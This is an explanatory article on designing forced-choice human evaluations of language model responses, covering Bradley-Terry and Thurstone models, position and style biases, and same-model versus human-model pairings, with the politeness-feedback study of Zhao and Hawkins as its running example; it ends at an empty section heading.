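# Asking people to choose between two language model responses: study design, order controls and model style

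## What a forced choice between two responses measures

In a forced choice, a person must pick one of two options and cannot call it a tie or answer "don't know". Researchers use forced choices to find out which responses people prefer from large language models (programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to reply to prompts). An evaluator, who may be an expert or a member of the public paid to do short tasks online, reads a prompt and two responses, then picks one. The responses may be a human–model pair, with one written by a person and the other by a model, or a same-model pair, with both written by one model. A single choice is weak evidence of a general preference, so researchers collect hundreds and calculate the preference share, the proportion of choices that went to one kind of response. If evaluators chose at random, the share would be about 50%.

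### One trial

Zhao and Hawkins (2025) applied the method to polite feedback in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. In a trial built from their materials, Jenny has written a poem but doesn't know how good it is, so she asks Karen, who knows a lot about poems, what she thought of it. The evaluator learns Karen's real opinion, zero hearts out of three, and her aim, which is both to inform Jenny and to make her feel good. The evaluator then sees two possible replies, with no name on either. One reads, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." The other praises Jenny's effort and the poem's potential, then adds that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement".

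An evaluator reads two replies, the first written by a paid participant and the second generated by a language model, and picks one. The researcher records only that choice, not the reason for it or the strength of the preference. An evaluator who was torn between the replies leaves the same record as someone who found one of them insulting.

In Zhao and Hawkins's study, 156 evaluators each compared one response written by a person with one written by a model in each of four scenarios. They chose the model's response 66% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires a theory of how people choose, and the usual theory is about a century old.

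### A hidden value, read with noise

Psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to sensations, developed in the nineteenth century around questions such as which of two weights feels heavier. When the weights are nearly equal, the same person gives different answers on different occasions, so experimenters recorded proportions of answers. Louis Thurstone taught these methods at the University of Chicago but found the weights dull. He later recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that it was more interesting to ask students which of two offences seemed more serious. That left him with a table of proportions but no physical scale to compare them with, because no instrument measures the seriousness of an offence. He spent months looking for an equation that would fit the whole table, so that he could erase some entries and reconstruct them from the rest.

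His answer appeared in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, begins by requiring the experimenter to specify what people are to compare: weight, say, or the excellence of handwriting. Each item then produces some reaction in the observer, and the reaction fluctuates. The same page of handwriting looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on the next. Thurstone defined his scale so that these fluctuations form a bell curve, with the item's scale value at the centre. An observer who faces two items compares the two momentary reactions and picks whichever is higher at that instant. The law connects the proportion of choices to the distance between the centres:

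$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values of the two items. $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion of choices for item 1, converted into standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 66% becomes 0.41, 84% becomes about 1). The two $\sigma$ terms are the spreads of the reactions to each item, and $r$ is the correlation between those reactions. In the simplest case, with equal spreads and $r = 0$, if item 1 gets 66% of the choices, its scale value is 0.58 of a spread above item 2's.

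The $r$ term matters because, as Thurstone pointed out, an observer in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, and a shift that affects both partly cancels when the observer compares them. If $r$ were 0.5, the same distance of 0.58 would produce a share of 72%. A preference share therefore measures the distance between two responses only relative to how inconsistent the evaluators are. Careless evaluators will pull the share towards 50% even if the distance is large.

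Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually good specimen makes the one beside it look worse than it would alone, exaggerating the gap. He thought this effect was slight for complicated things like handwriting and was willing to set $r$ to zero. It seems plausible that the effect is also slight for written replies, though a blunt reply may look blunter beside a warm one.

The formula that most researchers now use came out of food tasting. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explained the attraction: where no natural measuring scale exists and the palate tires, people judge more easily if they have few samples to deal with at a time. Each item gets a positive number for its worth, and the chance of choosing an item is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already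 proposed the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list wine tasting, university rankings and the development of language models among its later uses. They also give the version that is easiest to work with, which takes the logarithm of each worth as the item's score $s$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_A - s_B \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

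Here $p$ is the chance that an evaluator picks response A over response B. The left side of the first equation is the log-odds.

If A's score is 0.66 higher than B's, the odds in favour of A are $e^{0.66}$, or about 1.93 to 1. The probability that an evaluator chooses A is therefore 1.93 divided by 2.93, or about 66%. The matching digits are a coincidence, since a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Gaps add up, so if B is also 0.66 above a third response C, then A is 1.32 above C, and evaluators should choose A over C about 79% of the time. Researchers can test this prediction. If evaluators usually choose C over A, one score per response doesn't correctly describe their choices.

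The choice model can be tested only when three or more items are compared. With two sources, any single proportion converts into some gap, so Zhao and Hawkins's 66% gives a gap of about 0.66 between "model" and "human" regardless of how the evaluators made their choices.

Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's both assume that each response has a hidden value and that a choice is a noisy reading of the difference between two such values. The models use different curves to turn that difference into a probability, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted results are usually very similar. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a paper on how to choose which items to compare, describes the hidden values as "underlying true scores" for properties such as quality or loudness. "True" is a strong word for values on a scale that Thurstone himself called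 "at best an artificial construct".

The assumption is weakest when a group of people does the judging. Thurstone first proposed the law for one observer who judges the same pair repeatedly. He thought it safe to extend it to a group as long as the group "is not split in some curious way". Later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he doubted that people's liking for artichokes or oysters follows a bell curve. Bradley retells an example of a split group from his 1952 paper with Terry. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooling the judges hides this sharp disagreement, because the three diets then get 8, 12 and 10 choices out of 20, which looks like mild indifference. A preference share near 50% may therefore mean either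 that people don't care which response they get or that they have strong but opposing preferences.

### Choices with and without a correct answer

Zhao and Hawkins call their task a "two-alternative forced choice". The term comes from perception research, where it usually refers to a different kind of task, one in which the experimenter sets the stimuli and so knows the correct answer. In a typical experiment, a dim light comes on at the top or bottom of a screen and the observer has to say where it was, or two tones play one after the other and the observer has to say which was louder. UNSW's teaching page *Alternative designs* gives the standard summary of the results, which is the number of correct trials divided by the total. This accuracy measures how sensitive the observer is.

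Nobody can mark the choice between the two replies to Jenny as right or wrong. In *Type 1 and Type 2 Experiments*, the vision scientist George Sperling uses flashes of light to show which judgments can be marked. If two flashes differ only in intensity, one is brighter, and the experimenter can tell the observer whether she got it right. If one flash is red and the other blue, the experimenter knows their physical energy but has no independent way of knowing which looks brighter, and runs the experiment to find out. Sperling puts preference scales for drinks or cars in the same class as the red and blue flashes.

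Although feedback improves performance on questions with a correct answer, it makes the measurement invalid when there is none. Sperling's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If people are corrected every time they report the illusion, they will learn to stop reporting it, although the lines look just as unequal as before. Likewise, if a researcher corrects an evaluator for choosing the "wrong" reply to Jenny, the evaluator will learn what the researcher likes.

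A preference share measures how often people chose one response over another, not how often they were right. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone wrote that the proportions in his law are proportions of similar judgments, and that no objective criterion exists to make any of them correct. This is easiest to forget when the researcher has an expected answer. Zhao and Hawkins also showed evaluators an aligned response, written for the scenario on the screen, next to a misaligned response, written for the same scenario with a different number of hearts. When both responses came from people, evaluators chose the aligned one about 71% of the time. The other 29% of choices should not be called errors, because a reply written for a one-heart poem may do very well for a two-heart poem, and an evaluator can prefer it without having misread anything.

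### What a comparison leaves out

An alternative is to show evaluators one response at a time and ask for a rating, say from 1 to 7. Each rating is an absolute judgment, made without comparing the response to another on the screen. But people use scales differently. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, noted that some tasters spread their scores over the whole range and others stay in one part of it. He quoted two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because the difference between two samples shrank once a better third sample joined them. A choice between two responses is a relative judgment and doesn't require a scale, so a harsh evaluator and a lenient one can pick the same response even if they would disagree about every rating.

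Relative judgments have drawbacks too. One, which Bradley noted, is that ranking items hides how much they differ. He did not think this was always a loss, because when differences are tiny, a scale can suggest more precision than the judges have. Researchers can recover some of the missing information by pooling many choices, since a larger difference produces a more lopsided split. How well pairwise choices and single ratings work in practice is an empirical question.

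A forced choice does not measure how good either response is in absolute terms. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Scores of 0.66 and 0 predict a 66% share, and so do scores of 5.66 and 5. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) handles this by fixing the average score at zero. Two excellent replies to Jenny could give the same result as two dreadful ones. Zhao and Hawkins's 66% shows that evaluators tended to prefer the models' replies to the human ones, but we don't know whether they would have been glad to receive either.

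A forced choice does not record whether both responses are good or both are bad, but some studies let evaluators say so. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which compared the outputs of several language models, offered "both good" and "both bad" as answers. It then counted both as ties, so its rankings of the models did not reflect whether a tied pair was good or bad.

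### Choices that reflect something else

So far we have assumed that the evaluator chooses based on the difference the researcher has in mind. In Zhao and Hawkins's study, that difference is how well a reply serves Karen's opinion and her aim. At least three other things can affect the choice.

The position of the responses can affect a forced choice. An evaluator with no clear preference still has to choose, and may do so by always taking the option on the left. In *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) object to the common belief that forced choice removes this kind of bias. They point out that an observer who favours one location when unsure can produce data that look just like a real difference in perception. Suppose the model's response is always on the left, 40% of choices come from evaluators who cannot decide and click left,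 and the other 60% split evenly between the two sources. The model then receives 70% of the choices, even though the evaluators who had a preference did not favour it overall. Analysts can add a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model, but they can estimate it only if the study varies which side the model's response appears on.

Earlier questions can also affect a choice, an effect researchers call carryover. Zhao and Hawkins asked five questions about each scenario. An evaluator who has just turned down a reply because it gushed over a zero-heart poem may pay more attention to the hearts in the next question. Her second choice then depends partly on which question came first.

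The last is model style, meaning the length, formatting, hedging and favoured phrases typical of a model's writing. In a human–model pair, style varies with source. If people enjoy reading that kind of prose, they will choose the model's reply more often, whether or not it suits Jenny and her poem. Randomising the order of the options doesn't control for this, because the style stays with the response wherever it appears on the screen. Zhao and Hawkins suspect a similar effect in their own data, where evaluators may have paid too little attention to the hearts and the aim and chosen whichever reply "sounds nicer".

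## Choosing which responses to pair: human against model, or one model against itself

Changing the side of the screen on which a model's response appears doesn't change its style, so a researcher who wants to keep style out of the choice has to account for it when deciding which responses to pair. In a human–model pair, style differs along with everything else about the two writers, whereas two responses from the same model differ in something other than style, usually the scenario each one answers. Zhao and Hawkins used both kinds of pair in a single questionnaire.

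### The politeness study in full

Zhao and Hawkins took their scenarios from earlier research on politeness by Erica Yoon and colleagues. In each of the 13 stories, someone asks for an opinion on something they have done, such as writing a poem, making a film or giving a presentation. The speaker who answers has a real opinion of zero to three hearts, and may want to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both. Zhao and Hawkins added a "default" version that mentions no goal. Combining the 13 stories with four ratings and four goal conditions gives 208 scenarios.

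The human replies came from 156 people in the US and UK, recruited through Prolific and paid $15 an hour to type what they imagined the speaker would say. Each person answered four scenarios, mixed with four fillers about objects such as a video game. This produced 624 replies, three for every scenario. No one saw the same story twice, and each person got every rating and every goal once.

Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, then each answered all 208 scenarios once, for another 624 replies. Zhao and Hawkins told the models to be as concise as possible, to bring their replies close to human length. They also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects each word a model chooses, and at zero the model always takes the most likely word.

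The 156 evaluators were a new group. Each answered five questions on each of four scenarios, making 3,120 choices in all, or 624 per question. Zhao and Hawkins randomised the order of the questions and of the two options, and put a transition page between scenarios.

Suppose that Jenny's poem now gets two hearts, and that Karen wants to be accurate and informative without necessarily making Jenny feel good. One participant replied that the poem had merit and was pretty good. One model replied that Karen liked most of it, though a few places needed work. One of the five questions pairs a human reply with a model reply like these. The other four pair an aligned response with a misaligned one. In the two rating questions, the misaligned response was written for the same goal but a different number of hearts. In the two goal questions, it was written for the same two-heart poem but a different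 goal, such as making Jenny feel good.

| Question | Response A | Response B | Share for A, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or model | A model's reply | A person's reply | 66% |
| Goal, human text | A person's reply, meant to inform | Another person's reply, meant to make Jenny feel good | 65.9% |
| Goal, model text | A model's reply, meant to inform | The same model's reply, meant to make Jenny feel good | 75.0% |
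| Rating, human text | A person's reply to a two-heart poem | Another person's reply to a zero-heart poem | 70.8% |
| Rating, model text | A model's reply to a two-heart poem | The same model's reply to a zero-heart poem | 76.1% |

Zhao and Hawkins report the last four results as 15.9, 25.0, 20.8 and 26.1 percentage points above chance (50%). All five shares are too far from 50% to be luck. The preference for the models' replies varied with the goal, from about 72% when the speaker wanted to be informative to about 58% when the story gave no goal.

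The rating questions were a sanity check. If evaluators had been no more likely to choose a reply written for the right number of hearts, then either the replies didn't reflect the hearts or the evaluators weren't reading the scenarios. In either case, the other results would have meant little.

### What a human–model pair mixes together

Asking people to choose between a human reply and a model's resembles a decision they actually face about which to use. If the researcher only wants to know which one people would choose, every difference between the replies belongs in the comparison, including typos. But these differences make the result harder to explain. For example, the model's reply about Jenny's two-heart poem is 50% longer than the human reply and, unlike the human reply, mentions that some places need work. An evaluator could prefer the model's reply because Karen wanted to be informative,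 or because it sounds as if Karen put more thought into it.

The share ranged from 58% to 72% across goals, which is evidence, though not conclusive, that evaluators didn't simply like the models' prose. If they did, one might expect a similar share under every goal. But a model instructed to be informative also writes differently from one with no stated goal, so evaluators may have liked its informative prose best.

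A further problem is that the human responses can come from almost anyone. The 66% figure comes from comparing the models with people who were paid to type a quick reply. Zhao and Hawkins kept all of these people, including five who made an error in the warm-up questions, but were more selective about the models. They tried the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and left it out because it wrote too much, ignored instructions and in one case trailed off into a string of single letters. Leaving it out was sensible, but it means that the comparison was between selected models and unselected people.

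The result can be the opposite when the human responses come from professional writers. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, worked with a company that makes software for practising difficult conversations. They took 23 of a virtual character's lines from one scripted negotiation with a trainee. They then used a version of Llama 3, which they had fine-tuned on 90 of these scenarios, to write an alternative to each line. The model always continued the original script, so both lines in a pair answered the same conversation. Thirty-eight participants each went through about half of the negotiation and chose the better-fitting line at every turn.

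People chose the model's line less than half the time at 20 of the 23 turns. Its share ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19. Those percentages are consistent with about 19 people per turn, so 5% would be a single person, and the figure for any one turn is unreliable. The overall pattern is more convincing, though it comes from one negotiation and one fairly small model. The human lines probably had an advantage, because the rest of the script was written to go with them.

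The two studies used different models and different tasks, and Lu and colleagues took their human lines from a script that the company treats as best practice. The results therefore don't show that models are better than people at feedback and worse at negotiation. Because such differences matter, a report on a human–model comparison should state who the humans were, how much time and care they put in, and whether anyone discarded the weakest responses on either side.

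Researchers can better separate preferences about writing from preferences about content by holding the content roughly constant. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked raters to compare scientific texts written by people with a model's paraphrases of them. The raters leaned towards the paraphrases, most strongly on clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial portion of cases. They also disagreed about which version was more trustworthy. Since both versions are supposed to make the same points, a preference for one is mostly a preference about the writing. For Jenny's poem, the equivalent would be to have a model reword each human reply and ask evaluators to choose between the two versions. A paraphrase can still drop a qualification or add emphasis, so someone has to check that both versions make the same points.

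### Holding the source fixed

A same-model pair does roughly the opposite. It keeps the source the same and changes what the response is for. The Bradley–Terry model makes it easy to see why this helps. Suppose that a response's score $s$ is the sum of two parts: $f$, for how well it fits the scenario, and $h$, for how much evaluators like the source's general habits of writing. In a human–model pair, the difference between the scores is

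$$s_M - s_H = (f_M - f_H) + (h_M - h_H)$$

where $M$ stands for the model and $H$ for the person. The preference share depends on the total, so no number of choices will separate the two brackets. In a same-model pair, $h$ is the same on both sides and cancels out:

$$s_{\text{aligned}} - s_{\text{misaligned}} = f_{\text{aligned}} - f_{\text{misaligned}}$$

This assumes that a model's habits are worth the same amount in both responses, which is only roughly true.

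Zhao and Hawkins made sure that both responses in a model pair came from the same model. If the responses came from different models, evaluators might choose between them based on style. For example, the aligned response to Jenny's poem could come from a model that writes in clipped sentences, and the misaligned one from a model that opens every reply with a compliment. An evaluator might understand that Karen wanted to be informative but still pick the misaligned response because the aligned one seemed rude.

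Suppose the complimentary model's habits are worth 0.8 more than the clipped model's, and fitting the scenario is worth 0.9. These numbers are invented but realistic in size.

| Source of the aligned response | Source of the misaligned response | Score difference | Share for the aligned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model | The same model | 0.9 | 71% |
| Complimentary model | Clipped model | 1.7 | 85% |
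| Clipped model | Complimentary model | 0.1 | 52% |

A researcher studying the same two models would conclude that they adapt to the scenario extremely well under the second arrangement, but barely at all under the third.

Mixing the models at random removes the bias towards one model, but it still pulls the share towards 50%, and the pull is stronger when the models differ more. If each model supplies the aligned response half the time, the average share is about 69%, slightly below the 71% that same-model pairs would give. This happens because shares can't go above 100%, so a large advantage in style adds less to an already high share than an equal disadvantage takes away.

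The scenarios behind the two responses should also differ in only one feature. Zhao and Hawkins print replies to two versions of Jenny's poem, one with zero hearts and both goals, the other with two hearts and the informative goal. Those replies would make a poor pair, because an evaluator who chose correctly could have relied on either the number of hearts or the goal.

The size of the change also matters. A reply to a zero-heart poem should be easier to tell from a reply to a three-heart poem than from a reply to a one-heart poem. In Zhao and Hawkins's data, the vocabulary of zero-heart replies differs almost twice as much from that of three-heart replies as from that of one-heart replies. A study whose misaligned responses are mostly three hearts away will therefore get a higher share than one whose misaligned responses are one heart away, even with identical models. To compare results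 between studies, researchers need to know how far apart the two versions were in each.

### Two people against one model

In the politeness study, the human pairs and the model pairs don't have the same structure, so it is hard to tell from the results whether models adapt their replies better than people do. The aligned response got 75% in the model pairs and 66% in the human pairs for goals, and 76% and 71% for ratings.

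No writer saw the same story twice, so the aligned and misaligned human responses in a pair, such as the two replies about Jenny's poem, must come from different people. Zhao and Hawkins avoided this problem in the model pairs by taking both responses from one model. They did not measure how the difference in writers affected the human results, so any effect is inferred from the design, but a rough calculation suggests that it could be large.

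Suppose that people adapt to goals exactly as well as the models do, so that evaluators would choose the aligned reply 75% of the time if one person wrote both. Now suppose that each pair has two writers, and that one is enough better that evaluators would choose that person's reply 83% of the time if both replies fitted the scenario equally well. Evaluators would then choose the aligned reply 94% of the time when the better writer wrote it, and 38% of the time when the other writer did. The average is 66%, which is the human result.

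Differences between writers could explain the whole gap for goals, but only if evaluators would choose the better writer's reply 83% of the time. That would be a big difference in ability for people who are writing one or two sentences. At 69%, the aligned share would drop only to 72%, which accounts for about a third of the gap. The gap for ratings is smaller and would require a rate of about 75%. The same writers supplied both sets of pairs, so the same rate should explain both gaps, but with 624 choices per question the mismatch could easily be noise.

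*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) provides some evidence that people's replies vary more than models' do. It examined answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The human answers had a median length of 12 words and the model-written ones 31. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, the model-written answers averaged 0.535 with one another and the human ones 0.347. This supports the inference only indirectly, because the people in that survey were giving their own opinions, which naturally differ, whereas Zhao and Hawkins told their writers what the speaker thought of the poem.

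People may in fact adapt less. Someone who types a quick reply for money may write much the same thing whether Karen wants to be kind or informative. The published shares aren't enough to distinguish this from differences between writers.

One remedy is to have each person write both versions, but someone who has just written a kind reply about Jenny's poem will remember it when writing the informative one, and may exaggerate the contrast. A model avoids this problem if it receives each scenario in a separate prompt, because its earlier reply isn't included. Having people write the two versions a week apart would help, but some wouldn't come back for the second session.

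An easier check would be to put the models at the same disadvantage by adding pairs in which the aligned response comes from one model, such as GPT-4o, and the misaligned one from another, such as Claude, with the roles assigned at random. If the models' share fell from 75% to near 66%, the pairing would seem to explain the gap. If it stayed at 75%, that would be weaker evidence against that explanation, because three models probably differ less from one another than 156 people do.

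### Two random samples from one model

In another common use of same-model pairs, the researcher gives a model the same prompt twice and asks people which response they prefer. The two responses differ by chance, and neither is aligned or misaligned.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose themselves. In the opening turn, a participant wrote a prompt and saw up to four responses, each from a different model picked at random. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the model with the highest rating continued the conversation. At each later turn, of which there were about 19,000 across all conversations, the participant rated two responses from that model.

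PRISM let participants give both responses the same rating, so it isn't a forced-choice study, but a forced-choice study could use the same kinds of pairs. After the first turn, when both responses came from the same model, the average rating rose and the gap between the two ratings shrank. Kirk and colleagues expected both changes. Ratings rose because the participant had already picked a favourite model, and the gap shrank because two samples from one model are more alike in style and content than responses from different models.

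When two responses are nearly identical, evaluators have little basis for choosing, so a forced choice mostly produces noise. Kirk and colleagues tested the models beforehand and raised the temperature to 1.0 for any model whose default was too low to give two sufficiently different responses. Zhao and Hawkins used a temperature of zero, which suits pairs of aligned and misaligned responses because the scenario should make them differ. Two random samples would usually be the same at zero, so they need a higher temperature.

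In an aligned–misaligned pair, the researcher knows in advance which response fits the scenario, so a share of 75% has an obvious meaning. With two random samples, the researcher has no such knowledge. If the researcher labels them "sample 1" and "sample 2", each should get about 50% of the choices, and a clear departure from that would suggest a position effect or a software mistake. The useful information is which particular responses people prefer. Over thousands of pairs, an analyst can look for what the preferred responses have in common, or train a model to produce more like them.

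A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4o adjusts its feedback to the hearts should therefore write pairs as Zhao and Hawkins did. Random samples would be better for finding out which of GPT-4o's possible replies to a two-heart poem people like most.

### What same-model pairs cannot do

Same-model pairs can't show which of two models people prefer. Suppose evaluators choose model X's aligned responses over its misaligned ones 90% of the time, and model Y's 60% of the time. X may adapt better, or Y may write tactful replies that would suit almost any poem, so that its misaligned responses are nearly as good as its aligned ones. In the second case, people who saw X and Y side by side might prefer Y every time. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, and no comparison connects X's scores to Y's.

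To rank models, at least some evaluators have to compare responses from different models. Participants did this in PRISM's opening turns, where Cohere's Command ranked first, beating the other models in 71% of comparisons on average. A later study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), brought back 530 of the original participants to compare four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models trained on PRISM's ratings to an off-the-shelf model and to one that had only a description of the user in its prompt. But the two preferred models were also wordier and more flattering, so the ranking may partly reflect style.

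Human–model pairs can also be used to compare models indirectly. Zhao and Hawkins paired replies from each of three models with human replies, so an analyst could compare how often people chose each model's replies over the human ones. The 66% figure can't be used for this because it pools all three models.

The other limitation is that a model's style may change with the scenario. A model may gush when asked to make Jenny feel good, but add hedges and suggestions when asked to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins trained a simple text classifier to guess which of the four goals a reply was written for. It was right about 40% of the time for human replies and about 70% for the models' replies, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models' wording changes with the goal, and using the same model for both responses doesn't prevent that.

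If evaluators like gushing, they will choose the aligned response more often whenever the goal is to make Jenny feel good, and it will look as if they cared about the goal. A researcher can guard against this by making the gushing reply the aligned response in some questions and the misaligned one in others. Suppose that evaluators ignore the goal and choose the gushing reply 65% of the time. The aligned response then gets 65% of the choices when the goal is to make Jenny feel good and 35% when the goal is to inform her, for an average of 50%. As long as the roles are balanced, a fixed taste for one kind of writing can't produce an average like the 75% that Zhao and Hawkins found for the models. It can still distort the result for a single goal, so an aligned share that is high for kindness and low for information would be a warning sign.

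Balancing the roles doesn't show whether evaluators are judging a reply's substance or only its tone. If they choose the gushing reply only when Karen wants to be kind, and the suggestions only when she wants to be informative, they are responding to her goal. But they may be considering only whether the tone matches that goal, and not whether the advice about the poem is useful. This may not matter for a goal like making someone feel good, because the right tone is a large part of what the goal requires. It matters more for an informative goal, because a reply can sound like careful criticism and contain none. To separate the effects of tone and substance, a researcher would have to write pairs that differ only in substance.

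## Handling differences of style when the two sources differ

Only human–model pairs can show whether people would rather get feedback from a model or from a person, but the two replies in such a pair will usually differ in style. Evaluators may then choose a reply more for its style, such as its length or bold headings, than for what it says about the poem. Even though neither reply is labelled, they may also work out which one came from the model and choose based on what they think of AI.

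Bias from style and recognition of the source can each occur without the other. Evaluators may like a reply because it is long, even if they have no idea who wrote it. They may also recognise a chatbot by its phrasing when both replies are plain and equally long.

### When the style reveals the source

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran one of the most expensive human–model comparisons so far in *GDPval*. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made in response. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation were given the request and two or more unlabelled products to rank. A single comparison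 took more than an hour. Each model attempted each of these 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the human professionals' work in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties in the model's favour, so it is not the share of comparisons in which the model was preferred. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%. The professionals were still ahead, winning the other 52.4% of comparisons.

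Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but didn't change the style or content of the work. They acknowledge in a footnote that experts may have recognised the source anyway. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The paper doesn't report how often experts guessed correctly, so it's hard to say how much this affected the results, or in which direction. An accountant might rate a spreadsheet that looks machine-made lower or higher depending on their opinion of AI.

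The 2025 result is now well out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, gives wins-or-ties scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI didn't specify there whether experts or software did the grading, which could matter because the original study's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The April figures appear to be the latest on the original measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead lists ratings on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, has no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its version. On the usual scale for such ratings, Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between the two, but this doesn't measure how often either model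 matches a professional.

Hiding a model's style is difficult because so much of it comes from the training that makes the model useful. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of related models continue the openings of essays, news articles and other human texts. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, while the other had also gone through post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the others. Human evaluators are probably less sensitive than Pangram, especially when a reply has only one or two sentences, as in the politeness study. But the experiment shows that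 texts of similar length can still differ in ways that reveal their source.

An easy check is to ask evaluators, after their last choice, which replies they think a model wrote. Asking earlier would be a mistake, because evaluators would start looking for the AI in every later pair. If their guesses are no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain much of the preference share. If they do better than chance, the researcher can compare the choices of those who guessed correctly with the choices of those who didn't. This comparison is imperfect, because someone who liked a reply may assume for that reason that a person wrote it.

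### Changing the responses before anyone sees them

The simplest remedy is to tell the models to be brief. Zhao and Hawkins asked for replies that were as concise as possible, and Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep to 50 words. This takes almost no effort, but it only roughly evens out length. The model's reply about Jenny's two-heart poem was still 50% longer than the human one, and a 50-word limit allows replies of both 15 and 50 words.

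Instructions to be brief also change what the study measures. If GPT-4o would normally give Jenny three suggestions but gives her one to save words, evaluators are judging a shortened response, and the result may not apply to the model as people normally use it. Zhao and Hawkins had a good reason to accept this limitation, because their human writers also wrote very little. The limitation would be harder to justify in a study of whether people should take their poems to a chatbot.

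Instructions about appearance have similar limits. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, inspect its page layouts and avoid excess verbosity. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, but the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. Experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from fewer content mistakes, since the prompt also covered correctness.

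Researchers can also edit the formatting themselves, by removing bold text, headings and emoji from both responses or by putting both into the same template. Replies as short as those to Jenny have hardly any formatting to remove. In longer responses, formatting often has a purpose. A recipe is harder to follow without numbered steps, and a Python program stops working without its indentation. Adding headings and lists to the human response would avoid this damage, but evaluators would no longer see the response as the person wrote it. Neither edit changes the wording, so a model's characteristic phrases remain.

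Another option is to leave the responses alone and use only pairs of similar length. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes overall, 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other, and 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long. Matching on length would therefore have removed most of the longer answers' advantage, although part of that advantage may have come from better content.

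Matching discards many pairs, and the pairs that remain are unusual. In the survey about drones, for example, the typical model-written answer was more than twice as long as the typical human one. Matching those answers by length would select the longest human answers and the shortest model answers, and a preference between them might not hold for typical answers. If effort makes people write both longer and better answers, matching also favours the human side.

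The most informative remedy is to rewrite a response so that only one feature changes. To test bold text, for example, a researcher could make two versions of each model response, identical except for the bold, and pair each with the same human response. Each evaluator sees one version, chosen at random. If evaluators choose the model response 66% of the time with bold and 60% without, the bold caused the six-point difference, apart from chance. Showing evaluators both versions side by side would be a worse test, because they would immediately notice what the study was about.

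This works well for bold, which someone can add without changing the words. Length is much harder, because a longer reply has to contain something extra. If the researcher adds empty sentences, the experiment measures the effect of padding, which tells us little about how people react to a reply that is longer because it is more thorough. The experiment also requires many choices. An 80% chance of detecting a change in the share from 50% to 54% takes about 2,400 choices for each version. Zhao and Hawkins had 624 choices for each question.

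Rewriting could eventually happen inside the model. For each pair of related models, Anand and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity, took the difference between the averages, and removed activity in that direction while the post-trained model wrote. The share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by between 73 and 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, and by less than six points for two others. They found that the altered texts stayed relevant and coherent. However, the method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for models like GPT and Claude. It also has the same drawback as an instruction to be brief, because the altered model isn't the one people use.

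### Adjusting the choices afterwards

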